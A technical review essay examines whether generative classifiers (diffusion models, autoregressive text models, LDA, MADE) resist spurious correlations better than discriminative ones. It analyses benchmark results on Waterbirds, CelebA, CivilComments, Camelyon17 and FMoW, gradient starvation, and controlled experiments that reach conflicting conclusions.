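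Measurements of shape bias are also disputed. On the standard conflicting images, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has a texture preference of 0.77. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) puts it at 0.49 on a new dataset designed to make the shape and texture cues purer and more balanced. The paper also reports that adversarial training greatly raises the standard score without making a network more sensitive to shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original finding that these networks favour texture, based on tests that suppress features in a controlled way. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. For example, Jaini and colleagues pool the answers, while *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median over categories.

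The cue-conflict test also does not measure how much a classifier depends on the background. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* compares Stable Diffusion 2 with the same large OpenCLIP model that Wolff and colleagues tested on blurred images. The two models share a text encoder, so this comparison avoids one of the confounding factors in the one by Jaini and colleagues. The paper tests both models on 525 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, with the backgrounds altered and the objects left in place.

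| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Conflicting backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's score by 15 to 19 points and OpenCLIP's by five to seven. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's score by ten points and OpenCLIP's by less than one. OpenCLIP thus depended less on the background, even though its shape bias is only 60% on unblurred images, compared with 93% for an earlier version of Stable Diffusion.

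## Do generative classifiers rely less on spurious correlations?

The Stable Diffusion model in the background test had learned from captioned pictures on the web, where gulls appear against many backgrounds. A more direct test is to train both kinds of classifier on the same dataset with a strong spurious correlation, then test them on data where the correlation no longer holds. Li and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper on shortcut solutions. The generative classifier was the most accurate after the shift on all five of their benchmarks. But the generative and discriminative classifiers also differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of that lead comes from the generative objective.

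### Five datasets

Waterbirds, CelebA (where blond men are rare) and CivilComments all have a subpopulation shift. CivilComments consists of online comments that people rated as toxic or harmless. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that it has 269,000 training comments, each labeled for whether it mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or black. A classifier can learn to treat these mentions as a sign of toxicity.

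In Camelyon17, the task is to find tumour tissue on slides from a new hospital, which is a domain shift. FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, has both kinds of shift.

For the image datasets, Li and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model, the same type as Stable Diffusion, with class labels instead of captions. They compared it with discriminative ResNets of three sizes. For the comments, they trained a small autoregressive language model that is given the label and then predicts the text word by word, and compared it with a discriminative transformer. All classifiers started from random weights so that none could benefit from a better pretraining dataset.

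The comparison also included three discriminative methods designed to resist shortcuts. Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and uses it to pick out the examples a second network should concentrate on. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network, then trains again with more copies of the examples that network got wrong. The third method samples each class equally often, which helps if the spurious feature is associated with a rare class.

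Li and colleagues chose settings by class-averaged accuracy on in-distribution validation data, without using group labels, because a developer seldom knows which correlation will break. This disadvantages methods like Just Train Twice, whose inventors tuned it on validation data with group labels. Li and colleagues did not tune the diffusion model and used the default settings for generating images, but for the ResNets they searched over four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay.

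### The results

"Shifted" below means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it means accuracy at the new hospital. The groups in FMoW are regions of the world. The best alternative is whichever of the three special methods did best after the shift.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: in-distribution | Shifted | Best alternative: in-distribution | Shifted | Generative: in-distribution | Shifted |
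|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 88.1% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 94.1% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 52.1% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 90.1% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

After the shift, generative classifiers beat the best alternative by 46.5 points on Waterbirds, 12.5 on Camelyon17, 4.0 on FMoW, 3.3 on CivilComments and 0.5 on CelebA. The best alternative on CelebA was simply to sample blond and non-blond people equally often, and it did better than the generative classifier before the shift.

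The generative classifier's gain on CivilComments comes with lower accuracy on the original distribution. Out of 1,000 comments from that distribution, it gets 202 wrong, while the ordinary classifier gets 94 wrong.

Part of that trade may come from how the generative classifier treats class frequencies. Bayes' rule uses p(x|y) p(y), but Li and colleagues describe a text classifier that picks the label under which the comment is most probable. This amounts to assuming that toxic and harmless comments are equally common, when toxic ones are a small minority. A comment that is twice as probable under "toxic" as under "harmless" has a 67% chance of being toxic if the classes are equally common, but an 18% chance if only 10% of comments are toxic. Leaving out p(y) therefore produces many more "toxic" verdicts, which lowers average accuracy but, if the worst group consists of toxic comments, raises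 worst-group accuracy. This is probably not the only cause, because the discriminative classifier that sampled both classes equally still averaged 90.1%.

### Where the generative classifier is above the line

Li and colleagues plot accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it and divide the datasets into two groups. In one group, Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier is more accurate than the discriminative ones both before and after the shift. But it falls on the same trend line as they do, so it has no effective robustness on these datasets.

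On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifier is more accurate out-of-distribution than discriminative models with the same in-distribution accuracy would be expected to be. Its in-distribution accuracy is no better than that of the discriminative models it is compared with, or clearly worse. The paper tentatively reports the same pattern on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy.

The study's most striking result, the jump from 32.2% to 79.4% on Waterbirds, comes from a dataset where generative classifiers show no effective robustness. On the datasets where they do show it, their leads over the best alternative are the smallest. The missing p(y) complicates this evidence too, because a classifier that gives up average accuracy for accuracy on a rare class moves left and up on an effective robustness plot, even if it uses exactly the same features.

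The 12.5-point lead on Camelyon17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because models with equal in-distribution accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy at the new hospital, as Miller and colleagues found. The diffusion results in the plot also come from checkpoints of a single training run, whereas each discriminative point is a separate run. A second version of the diffusion classifier, which compresses the images differently, reached 93.8% at the new hospital, so the first version's 90.8% was probably not a fluke.

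Li and colleagues also found effective robustness on Living-17 and Entity-30, two datasets in which the subclasses that make up each class differ between training and test. The effect was much stronger on Entity-30. They took the discriminative scores from an earlier paper by other researchers, and these scores included networks with stronger augmentation and adversarial training. Both datasets test whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar members of a class, but neither contains a planted spurious feature like the forest behind the bird.

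These results do not favour the causal explanation over its rivals. By the editing test of Castro and colleagues, the annotators' labels in CelebA and CivilComments are effects of the photograph or comment, yet these two datasets show the clearest effective robustness. In the abstract of a 2024 workshop version, Li and colleagues wrote that generative classifiers model all features, "both causal and spurious". The conference version replaces "causal" with "core", which is the strongest wording the experiments can support.

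### Baselines from scratch

A worst-group accuracy of 32.2% on Waterbirds is very low compared with other published results. Waterbirds is a small dataset for training a ResNet from random weights, and most researchers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird. The next table compares the results of Li and colleagues with the worst-group accuracies that *Just Train Twice* reports for pretrained networks. The column for group labels refers to the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss and so needs the group label of every training example.

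| Dataset | Ordinary, from scratch | Ordinary, pretrained | Just Train Twice, pretrained | Group labels, pretrained | Generative, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 61.4% |

On Waterbirds, the generative classifier beat ordinary training by 47 points, but pretraining and different tuning close about 40 points of that gap. Just Train Twice gained almost nothing when Li and colleagues trained it from scratch, but it beats the generative classifier on all three datasets when it has a pretrained network and a validation set with group labels. Claims that generative classifiers are the state of the art on these benchmarks therefore hold only under the rules of this study, which allow no pretraining and no knowledge of the groups.

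Those rules are defensible, because a pretrained network brings in outside information and developers lack group labels when nobody has noticed the shortcut. The pretrained results also favour the generative classifier in one respect. It averaged 96.8% on Waterbirds, slightly less than the ordinary pretrained network's 97.3%, but scored 79.4% on its worst group, compared with 72.6%. The ordinary pretrained network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence also averaged 97.3% but scored only 60.0% on its worst group. If the papers compute the average in the same way, the generative classifier's result is a sign of effective robustness on a dataset where Li and colleagues did not find any. It is only weak evidence, though, because the two ordinary networks differed by 12.6 points on the worst group despite having the same average.

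Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and found that pretraining helped but closed little of the gap to the generative classifier. The published figure of 47.2% fits with this, since an ordinary pretrained network also does badly on blond men. But a network learns little about hair colour from ImageNet, so Waterbirds would have been the harder test.

The baselines for the hospital and satellite datasets, Camelyon17 and FMoW, look sounder. Koh and colleagues, who assembled both for WILDS, reported that ordinary training reached 70.3% accuracy on Camelyon17 without pretraining and 32.3% on FMoW's worst region with pretraining. The generative classifier beats both figures.

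### An autoencoder with outside training

The diffusion model also relied partly on outside data. Like Stable Diffusion, it works on images compressed by an autoencoder, in this case from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Li and colleagues took the autoencoder from the original work on latent diffusion, whose developers had trained it on a large collection of other photographs, while the ResNets had no comparable pretrained component.

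To see whether this mattered, they replaced the autoencoder with a much cruder compression. They cut each image into 8-by-8-pixel patches and used principal component analysis, a standard linear method, to reduce the 192 numbers in each patch to four. They fitted it separately to each dataset, so it used no outside data. The replacement raised accuracy at Camelyon17's new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%.

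Li and colleagues conclude that the pretrained autoencoder has no consistent effect, because replacing it with a linear summary of small image patches improved results on two of the three datasets they tried. This understates its effect on the headline result, Waterbirds, where the replacement removes 17.7 points, more than a third of the lead over ordinary training. Some of that loss may come from the linear summary blurring details that distinguish one bird from another, rather than from the lack of outside data. The remaining lead over a ResNet trained on the same images is almost 30 points, which is perhaps the fairest single number in the study for comparing the two approaches without outside data.

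### 395 million parameters against 26 million

The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, while a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Li and colleagues tested whether size explains the difference in performance by training a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152, again with many settings for each. The larger networks were no better on Waterbirds and Camelyon17. On FMoW, the ResNet-101 improved on the ResNet-50, but the ResNet-152 brought no further improvement. They say they can "confidently conclude" that size is not responsible.

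This is reasonable evidence that adding layers to a ResNet does not eliminate its reliance on backgrounds. The evidence is narrower than the conclusion, though, because a ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the diffusion model. The diffusion model also has a different architecture, a U-Net, which nobody trained to predict labels directly. Among generative models, greater size helped on FMoW and CivilComments, but on data from Camelyon17's new hospital, a small diffusion model did significantly better than one 5.5 times as large, apparently because the large one overfitted.

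The comparison on text is much better controlled. There the generative model is the smaller one, with 42 million parameters against 67 million for the discriminative transformer. Li and colleagues also trained their autoregressive architecture as a discriminative classifier, with the label at the end of the comment and a loss on the label alone. Architecture and size then match exactly:

| Model on CivilComments | In-distribution | Worst group |
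|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive architecture, trained to predict the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Discriminative transformer from the main comparison | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Autoregressive architecture, generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Changing only the objective and the position of the label raises worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points, which is the paper's strongest evidence that the objective matters. But the two discriminative models differ from each other by 17.6 points, while the generative classifier beats the better one by 8.1 points. On this dataset, the choice of network and training recipe can matter as much as the choice between p(y|x) and p(x|y).

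Like other diffusion classifiers, these need a lot of compute to classify an image. Each image took 200 passes through the network on the two-class datasets and 8,200 on FMoW, which has 62 classes.

### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have mostly tested different datasets and shifts, with results less favourable to generative classifiers, as in the ImageNet comparison by Chen and colleagues. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of ImageNet objects with one nuisance, such as snow, increasing step by step. For each class and nuisance, they trained a small add-on to the generator to control the nuisance's strength, and they removed pictures that no longer showed the right object. On snow and on a cartoon style, a diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet was less robust than a supervised one.

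That result is stronger evidence against a general claim of robustness than against the claim about shortcuts. Falling snow hides part of an object and changes its texture, but snow was not correlated with the label during training, as water was with waterbirds. A classifier can therefore do badly on snowy images without relying on backgrounds. The background test on ImageNet photographs, in which Stable Diffusion lost more accuracy than OpenCLIP, is more relevant to shortcuts, although neither model was trained on a dataset with a planted correlation.

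Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025) used synthetic brain images to study this question in *Does a diffusion-based generative classifier avoid shortcut learning in medical image analysis?* Synthetic images let a researcher decide exactly which feature is the disease and which is the shortcut. In their study of text classifiers, Kasa and colleagues cite this paper and the work of Li and colleagues as evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts. However, the paper is subtitled "an initial investigation", and synthetic brain images are very different from hospital scans.

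*Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, 2025) tested diffusion classifiers on real chest X-rays and photographs of possible melanomas. Their accuracy was competitive with that of the best discriminative classifiers, whether they were adapted from general image generators or trained from scratch. But competitive accuracy does not show which features a classifier used. The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token was also reasonably accurate. For satellite images, the main evidence is still the FMoW result of Li and colleagues.

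There is also direct evidence that image generators learn spurious correlations. *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) found that standard conditional diffusion models fail to treat independent attributes as independent, even when every combination of attributes occurs in training. The failure is much worse when some combinations are missing. Li and colleagues found a more encouraging sign in CelebA. When they generated pictures from the same starting noise at successive stages of training, blond men became more probable at later stages. They interpret this as the model separating hair colour from gender, but a few sample pictures are weak evidence for that, and they concede that what a model can generate need not be what it uses to classify.

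*Chroma-VAE* (2022) assumes that a generative classifier will learn the shortcut. It trains a variational autoencoder as a classifier so that the shortcut ends up in a small part of the latent code, which is possible because shortcuts tend to take little information to encode. A second classifier then learns from the rest of the code, which keeps the image's other features because the autoencoder models the whole image. The protection comes from discarding the part that contains the shortcut.

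Kasa and colleagues (2026) object that the image studies, including those of Li and Stanley, don't compare generative and discriminative classifiers with the same capacity and training budget. Kasa and colleagues also tested classifiers on CivilComments, a benchmark that Li and colleagues used, and found that their purely generative classifier had lower worst-group accuracy than a discriminative one at every model size.

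## Why might modelling the whole input prevent shortcuts?

Li and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that once a discriminative classifier has found a good shortcut, most training examples teach it little more. A generative classifier, which models the whole input, would keep learning from those examples even after finding the shortcut.

### Gradient starvation

Discriminative classifiers for two classes usually train on the logistic loss. Let m be the margin, meaning the log-odds that the classifier gives to the correct class, and p the corresponding probability. The loss and its slope are

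ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

dℓ/dm = −1/(1 + e^m) = −(1 − p)

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to this slope, so an example's influence shrinks as the classifier assigns a higher probability to the correct class. An example at p = 50% has a factor of 0.5, and one at p = 98% has 0.02. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes the same effect for any number of classes, where the gradient from a group of examples vanishes once the network classifies them all correctly and confidently.

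Suppose a linear classifier is trained on 100 bird photographs. The feet indicate the right class in all of them, and the background does so in 95. The classifier starts with a weight of zero on each feature, so each photograph contributes 0.5 to the gradient that raises the weight on the feet, for a total of 50. If the classifier learns the background first, perhaps because water and forest fill most of the picture, the background's weight settles at ln(95/5) = 2.94. The classifier then gives the right class a probability of 95% in the 95 photographs and 5% in the other five. The 95 photographs' contribution to the gradient on the feet falls from 47.5 to 4.75, while the other five's rises from 2.5 to 4.75. The total is now 9.5, less than a fifth of what it was, and half of it comes from five photographs.

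This small classifier would still learn to use the feet eventually, because nothing else explains the five exceptions. A large network can instead memorise those five pictures by details such as a twig in one and a cloud in another, and then they too stop affecting what it learns.

The name "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made the idea more general. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* the fully trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

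dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

so that strengthening feature i leaves the network responding less to feature j. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the network's learning of the two is coupled. The proof covers two classes and very wide networks, whose output is nearly linear in their weights.

They also showed the effect in a small network trained on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a harder case, where the label depends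 on two inputs jointly and a third input offers a shortcut.

### Why memorising can be cheaper

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. Each example had a core feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the core feature's. The classifier got every training example right, including those where the shortcut didn't match the label, but its accuracy fell below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the core feature would have scored 100% on both.

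Many linear classifiers can separate such data. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Using the shortcut instead requires a weight of only 0.1, because its values are so large, and the sum is 0.01.

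Suppose there is a single exception. The shortcut gives it a margin of −1, so it needs another 2 to reach +1. Small weights on about 300 noise features, matched to that example's own noise, can supply this while adding only about 4/300, or 0.013, to the squared norm of the weights. The shortcut and the memorised noise together bring the squared norm to roughly 0.02, or a little more after allowing for the effect of the noise weights on other examples, which is still far below 1.

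Each further exception makes a shortcut harder to use, so a classifier is most likely to adopt one when the minority group, where the shortcut fails, is small. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a classifier must rely substantially on a spurious feature if fitting the minority takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset without that feature.

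Discriminative training can also be modified to reduce shortcuts. Puli and colleagues designed losses that push all margins towards the same value instead of letting them grow. In their linear setting, with more examples than features, a classifier with equal margins can use only the core feature. On several image and text tasks, these losses performed as well as or better than two-stage training methods. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. On CelebA, a variant with four tunable settings raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Starvation therefore seems to be a problem with the logistic loss and gradient descent, and modelling p(x|y) is only one possible fix.

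### What the generative loss leaves to learn

If the background and the feet are independent within each class, the generative loss for a photograph is a sum of separate terms:

−log p(x|y) = −log p − log p(feet|y)

An image of a waterbird on a lake may show both water and webbed feet, and a generative model has to predict both. If the model gives water a probability of 95% for waterbirds, its loss on the background is 0.05. If it has learned nothing about feet and gives webbed ones a probability of 50%, it has a further loss of 0.69, however well it predicts the background. Raising that probability to 98% would cut the second loss to 0.02. With the logistic loss, by contrast, a model that already identifies the bird confidently from the background has little to gain from learning about the feet.

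Li and colleagues looked for this difference on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. They measured the length of each comment's gradient and tracked the average for each group through training. In the discriminative model, the majority's average soon vanished, while the minority's started high and eventually decayed. In the generative model, the two groups' averages stayed similar throughout and grew slightly.

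The discriminative result is what one would expect from starvation followed by memorisation. The generative result is weaker evidence, because the gradient for a single example can stay large even when the model has nothing left to learn. Suppose 70% of the birds in a class have webbed feet and the model's estimate is exactly 70%. Each bird with webbed feet pulls the estimate up with a strength of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and each of the others pulls it down with a strength of 1/0.3, or 3.33. These pulls cancel over the whole class, but none of them is zero. Li and colleagues note that the gradient for a single example never vanishes, since a generative model can always make that example more likely. Much of the gradient may also come from predicting words that have nothing to do with toxicity.

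### LDA against logistic regression

For a case simple enough to analyse, Li and colleagues turned to artificial data with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The core feature is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ. The spurious feature equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets its scale. All other features are noise. The discriminative method is logistic regression, and the generative one is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the method Efron studied. With class means μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, its weights are

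w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

When features are independent within each class, as they are here, each weight is the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. The core feature's weight is therefore 2/σ². The spurious feature averages 0.8B in one class and −0.8B in the other, and its variance within a class is B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B², or about 4.4/B.

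The figures in the table are calculated from these formulas, not taken from the paper. They assume that B is 1 and that data is unlimited. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns the exact log-odds, in which the spurious feature has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2.

| σ of core feature | Core weight, both methods | Spurious weight, LDA | Spurious weight, logistic | Minority accuracy, LDA | Minority accuracy, logistic |
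|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 63% | 84% |

The 63% can be worked out from a minority example in the positive class. The core feature adds 5.6 on average and the spurious feature subtracts 4.4, which leaves 1.1. The core feature's contribution has a standard deviation of 5.6 × 0.6 = 3.3, so the total is positive 63% of the time. A classifier that used only the core feature would get 95% of each group right.

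At σ = 0.15, LDA and logistic regression are both almost perfect with unlimited data, so any difference between them must come from limited data. With 1,026 features, Li and colleagues found that the two methods had similar accuracy on the training distribution, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority group. LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression relied on that feature until it had thousands of examples. At σ = 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both on the training distribution and under shift.

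The unlimited-data calculation suggests one reason for the reversal. The spurious feature takes only two values, but LDA treats it as Gaussian, and this doubles its weight from 2.2 to 4.4. The error grows as the correlation strengthens. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, LDA gives it a weight of 9.5 and logistic regression 2.9. At σ = 0.6, minority accuracy is then 12% for LDA and 78% for logistic regression.

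It is also unclear how much of LDA's success at σ = 0.15 comes from modelling the input. For two classes, LDA is equivalent to a least-squares fit of the labels, provided that both methods use the same regularisation when there are more features than examples. *On the Equivalence of Linear Discriminant Analysis and Least Squares* (Lee and Kim, 2015) recalls this result and extends it to more classes. A discriminative method with a squared loss can therefore find the same direction without modelling the inputs. The squared loss penalises margins that are too large or too small, which pushes them towards a common value. Puli and colleagues got a classifier to use the core feature by pushing margins towards a common value. Kasa and colleagues object that LDA has a closed-form solution while logistic regression is fitted step by step, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the objective with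 that of the fitting procedure. In their version of the experiment, which used neural networks, the discriminative model did better.

### Phase diagrams

Li and colleagues then mapped which method does better as the data vary, using 32 training examples and 1,024 features. Each map, which they call a generalization phase diagram, has the scale of the spurious feature on one axis and the variance of the noise on the other. Separate maps show different values of σ. The main regions are:

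| Data | More accurate on the training distribution | More accurate under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Large noise | LDA | LDA |
| Small noise | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Moderate noise, strong shortcut | Logistic regression | LDA |

The remaining case, in which LDA does better than logistic regression on the training distribution but worse under shift, almost never occurred. Noise matters because logistic regression can easily memorise the training data when the noise features are large, but cannot gain much margin by memorising when they are small. In the third region, memorising hurts logistic regression somewhat, but the shortcut compensates until the correlation changes. LDA also relies more on the spurious and noise features as σ grows.

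Li and colleagues place Waterbirds and FMoW in the first region, CelebA and CivilComments in the third, and Camelyon17 on the border between them. They inferred these placements from the benchmark results, so the diagrams describe the results but did not predict them. They acknowledge that the scale of a shortcut and the variance of noise are hard to identify in real images or text. They also argue that generative classifiers should do comparatively better as shortcuts or noise get stronger, since neither has an upper limit. But the core feature's variance has no upper limit either, and raising it favours logistic regression.

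LDA gives high weights to features that differ greatly between classes relative to their variation within each class. The core feature got a weight of 88.9 because σ was small, but a spurious feature can also vary little within each class. If it matched the label 99% of the time, its weight would be 49.5, almost nine times that of the core feature at σ = 0.6. A metal token that appeared on nearly every X-ray of a sick patient would get a high weight for the same reason, though it has no causal connection with the disease. Discriminative models also have this preference. *Freeze then Train* (2022) concludes that ordinary discriminative training learns core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones.

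### Learning a feature and using it

Even a model that has learned the core feature may not base its decisions on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them with the original backgrounds and with plain grey ones:

| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
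|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognise the birds about equally well in all three cases. They failed on the minority groups because their last layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of images with balanced groups, raised worst-group accuracy to the level of the best existing methods. Li and colleagues included this technique in their comparison, but without group labels, so it balanced only the classes.

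Pretraining may have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on images that joined an easy handwritten digit to a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A simple classifier trained on their internal features could still identify the harder picture's class accurately when the picture showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the correlation between digit and label was 99% or 95%, the classifier was accurate for all three kinds of picture. In these tests, starvation kept a network from learning the core feature only when the shortcut was perfect and the core feature was much harder to learn.

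The output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues worked in a similar way on coloured digits, where colour predicted the label in training but was misleading in the test. It raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, with settings tuned on the test environment. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. The penalised network made less confident predictions from colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

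The matched comparison by Li and colleagues on CivilComments also included a model trained to predict both the words and the label, which separates learning from use more directly:

| Objective | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label after the comment, p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict every word, then the label, p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Predict every word given the label, p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

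The second model had to model the whole comment, yet it did no better on the worst group than the first. Li and colleagues conclude that the generative objective does not help simply by teaching better features. This result also limits their own explanation, because the second model's word predictions kept supplying a training signal after the label had become easy to predict, but nothing made its label prediction use what it learned from them. The third model has no separate label prediction, so every word it scores can affect the decision. Leaving out p(y) may still account for part of the third model's lead.

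## Why do some controlled experiments find the opposite?

On CivilComments, Li and colleagues got their best worst-group accuracy by scoring every word of a comment under each label. In 2026 Kasa and colleagues tried the same method on the same dataset. At every model size, its worst-group accuracy was the lowest, or tied for the lowest, of the four methods they compared. In their experiments on artificial data, discriminative models also outperformed generative models of nearly equal size with identical training.

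### Two small networks

The artificial data resemble those of Li and colleagues, except that the spurious feature can take more than two values. A hidden attribute matches the label in 90% of examples, and the spurious feature is the value of that attribute plus Gaussian noise. There are between 2 and 64 noise features.

Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 units. The discriminative network has 17,410 parameters and the generative one has 18,440. The generative network is a masked autoencoder, introduced in *MADE* (2015), which removes connections from an ordinary autoencoder so that each output depends only on earlier inputs. Given the label, it predicts the features one at a time, as an autoregressive image generator does with tokens. For each feature, it calculates the mean and spread of a Gaussian, which is one factor of the likelihood.

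Both networks had the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and the same rule for when to stop training.

The discriminative network was more accurate than MADE, both overall and on the worst group, with small, medium and large training sets. Adding noise features hardly affected the discriminative network but reduced MADE's accuracy almost to chance. When the core feature became less variable relative to the spurious one, the discriminative network improved and MADE stayed about the same. The discriminative network drew a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature, while MADE's boundary was curved and favoured the majority groups.

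Kasa and colleagues then repeated the test with small transformers that treat each feature as a token. The discriminative transformer predicts the label from all the features at once, and the generative one predicts each feature from the label and the features before it. The discriminative transformer again had higher worst-group accuracy.

The models are less closely matched in size than their parameter counts, because the counts include connections that MADE's masks switch off. Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017), in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, assume that masking removes about half of the connections. The mismatch probably matters little with only four features to model. With 64 noise features, MADE has 42,372 parameters against 25,346 and still performs worse.

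Kasa and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a generative classifier has to capture every regularity in the input, so its model of each class includes the spurious feature, whereas a discriminative classifier can ignore features that don't help predict the label. But a feature that matches the label 90% of the time helps a discriminative classifier too, and perfect classifiers of both kinds would weigh it identically. The gap must come from a more specific cause, such as limited data, imperfect training or a model of the wrong form.

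### One Gaussian for two peaks

One plausible explanation is that the model has the wrong form, although Kasa and colleagues don't make this argument. If the two values of the spurious attribute are set at +1 and −1, then within the positive class the spurious feature clusters around +1 in 90% of examples and around −1 in the other 10%. MADE has to fit both clusters with a single Gaussian.

Linear discriminant analysis had the same error, and if the peaks are narrow, the effect is the same. The spurious feature contributes 4.4 to the log-odds instead of 2.2, and at a core standard deviation of 0.6, minority accuracy is about 63% instead of 84%. For MADE, the error is worse at unusual values of the feature. Under the exact posterior, the spurious feature contributes at most 2.2, because even certainty about the attribute is only nine-to-one evidence about the label. Under the single Gaussian,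 the contribution keeps growing with the feature's value and reaches 6.7 at a value of 1.5.

Changing the order of the features would not help here, because the spurious feature has two peaks within each class whichever other features MADE conditions on. In other data the order can matter. Papamakarios and colleagues let x₂ be Gaussian and set x₁ to x₂²/4 plus noise. MADE easily predicts x₁ from x₂ but fails to predict x₂ from x₁, because an x₁ of 4 means that x₂ is near +4 or −4, and a single Gaussian has only one peak. A stack of five such models learned the density in the difficult order. The single-Gaussian version can also model real data very poorly. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, its average log-likelihood given the class was 187, against 2,030 for a plain Gaussian fitted to each class.

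However, misspecification can account for only part of what Kasa and colleagues saw. MADE has the right form for the noise features, which are Gaussian, but they did the most damage. The size of the error also depends on how narrow the peaks are. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the contribution at the peak is 2.6, not much above the correct 2.2. In addition, the best single-Gaussian fit would have a straight boundary that responds strongly to the core feature, whereas MADE's boundary was curved and hardly responded to it. In the single-Gaussian fit, a core standard deviation of 0.15 would give the core feature a weight of 88.9, which would far outweigh any error in the spurious feature's weight.

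So MADE probably had not found the best fit that its form allows. Small errors in many factors could be one cause. If each of 64 noise features adds an independent error of about 0.5 to the log-odds, the total error is typically about 4, enough to change many decisions. Li and colleagues did not see this problem with linear discriminant analysis, even with 1,024 noise features, but that method calculates its solution directly instead of training a network.

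MADE also had no advantage on small training sets, although *Inference with Discriminative Posterior* (2008) predicts an advantage there when a generative model is at least approximately correct.

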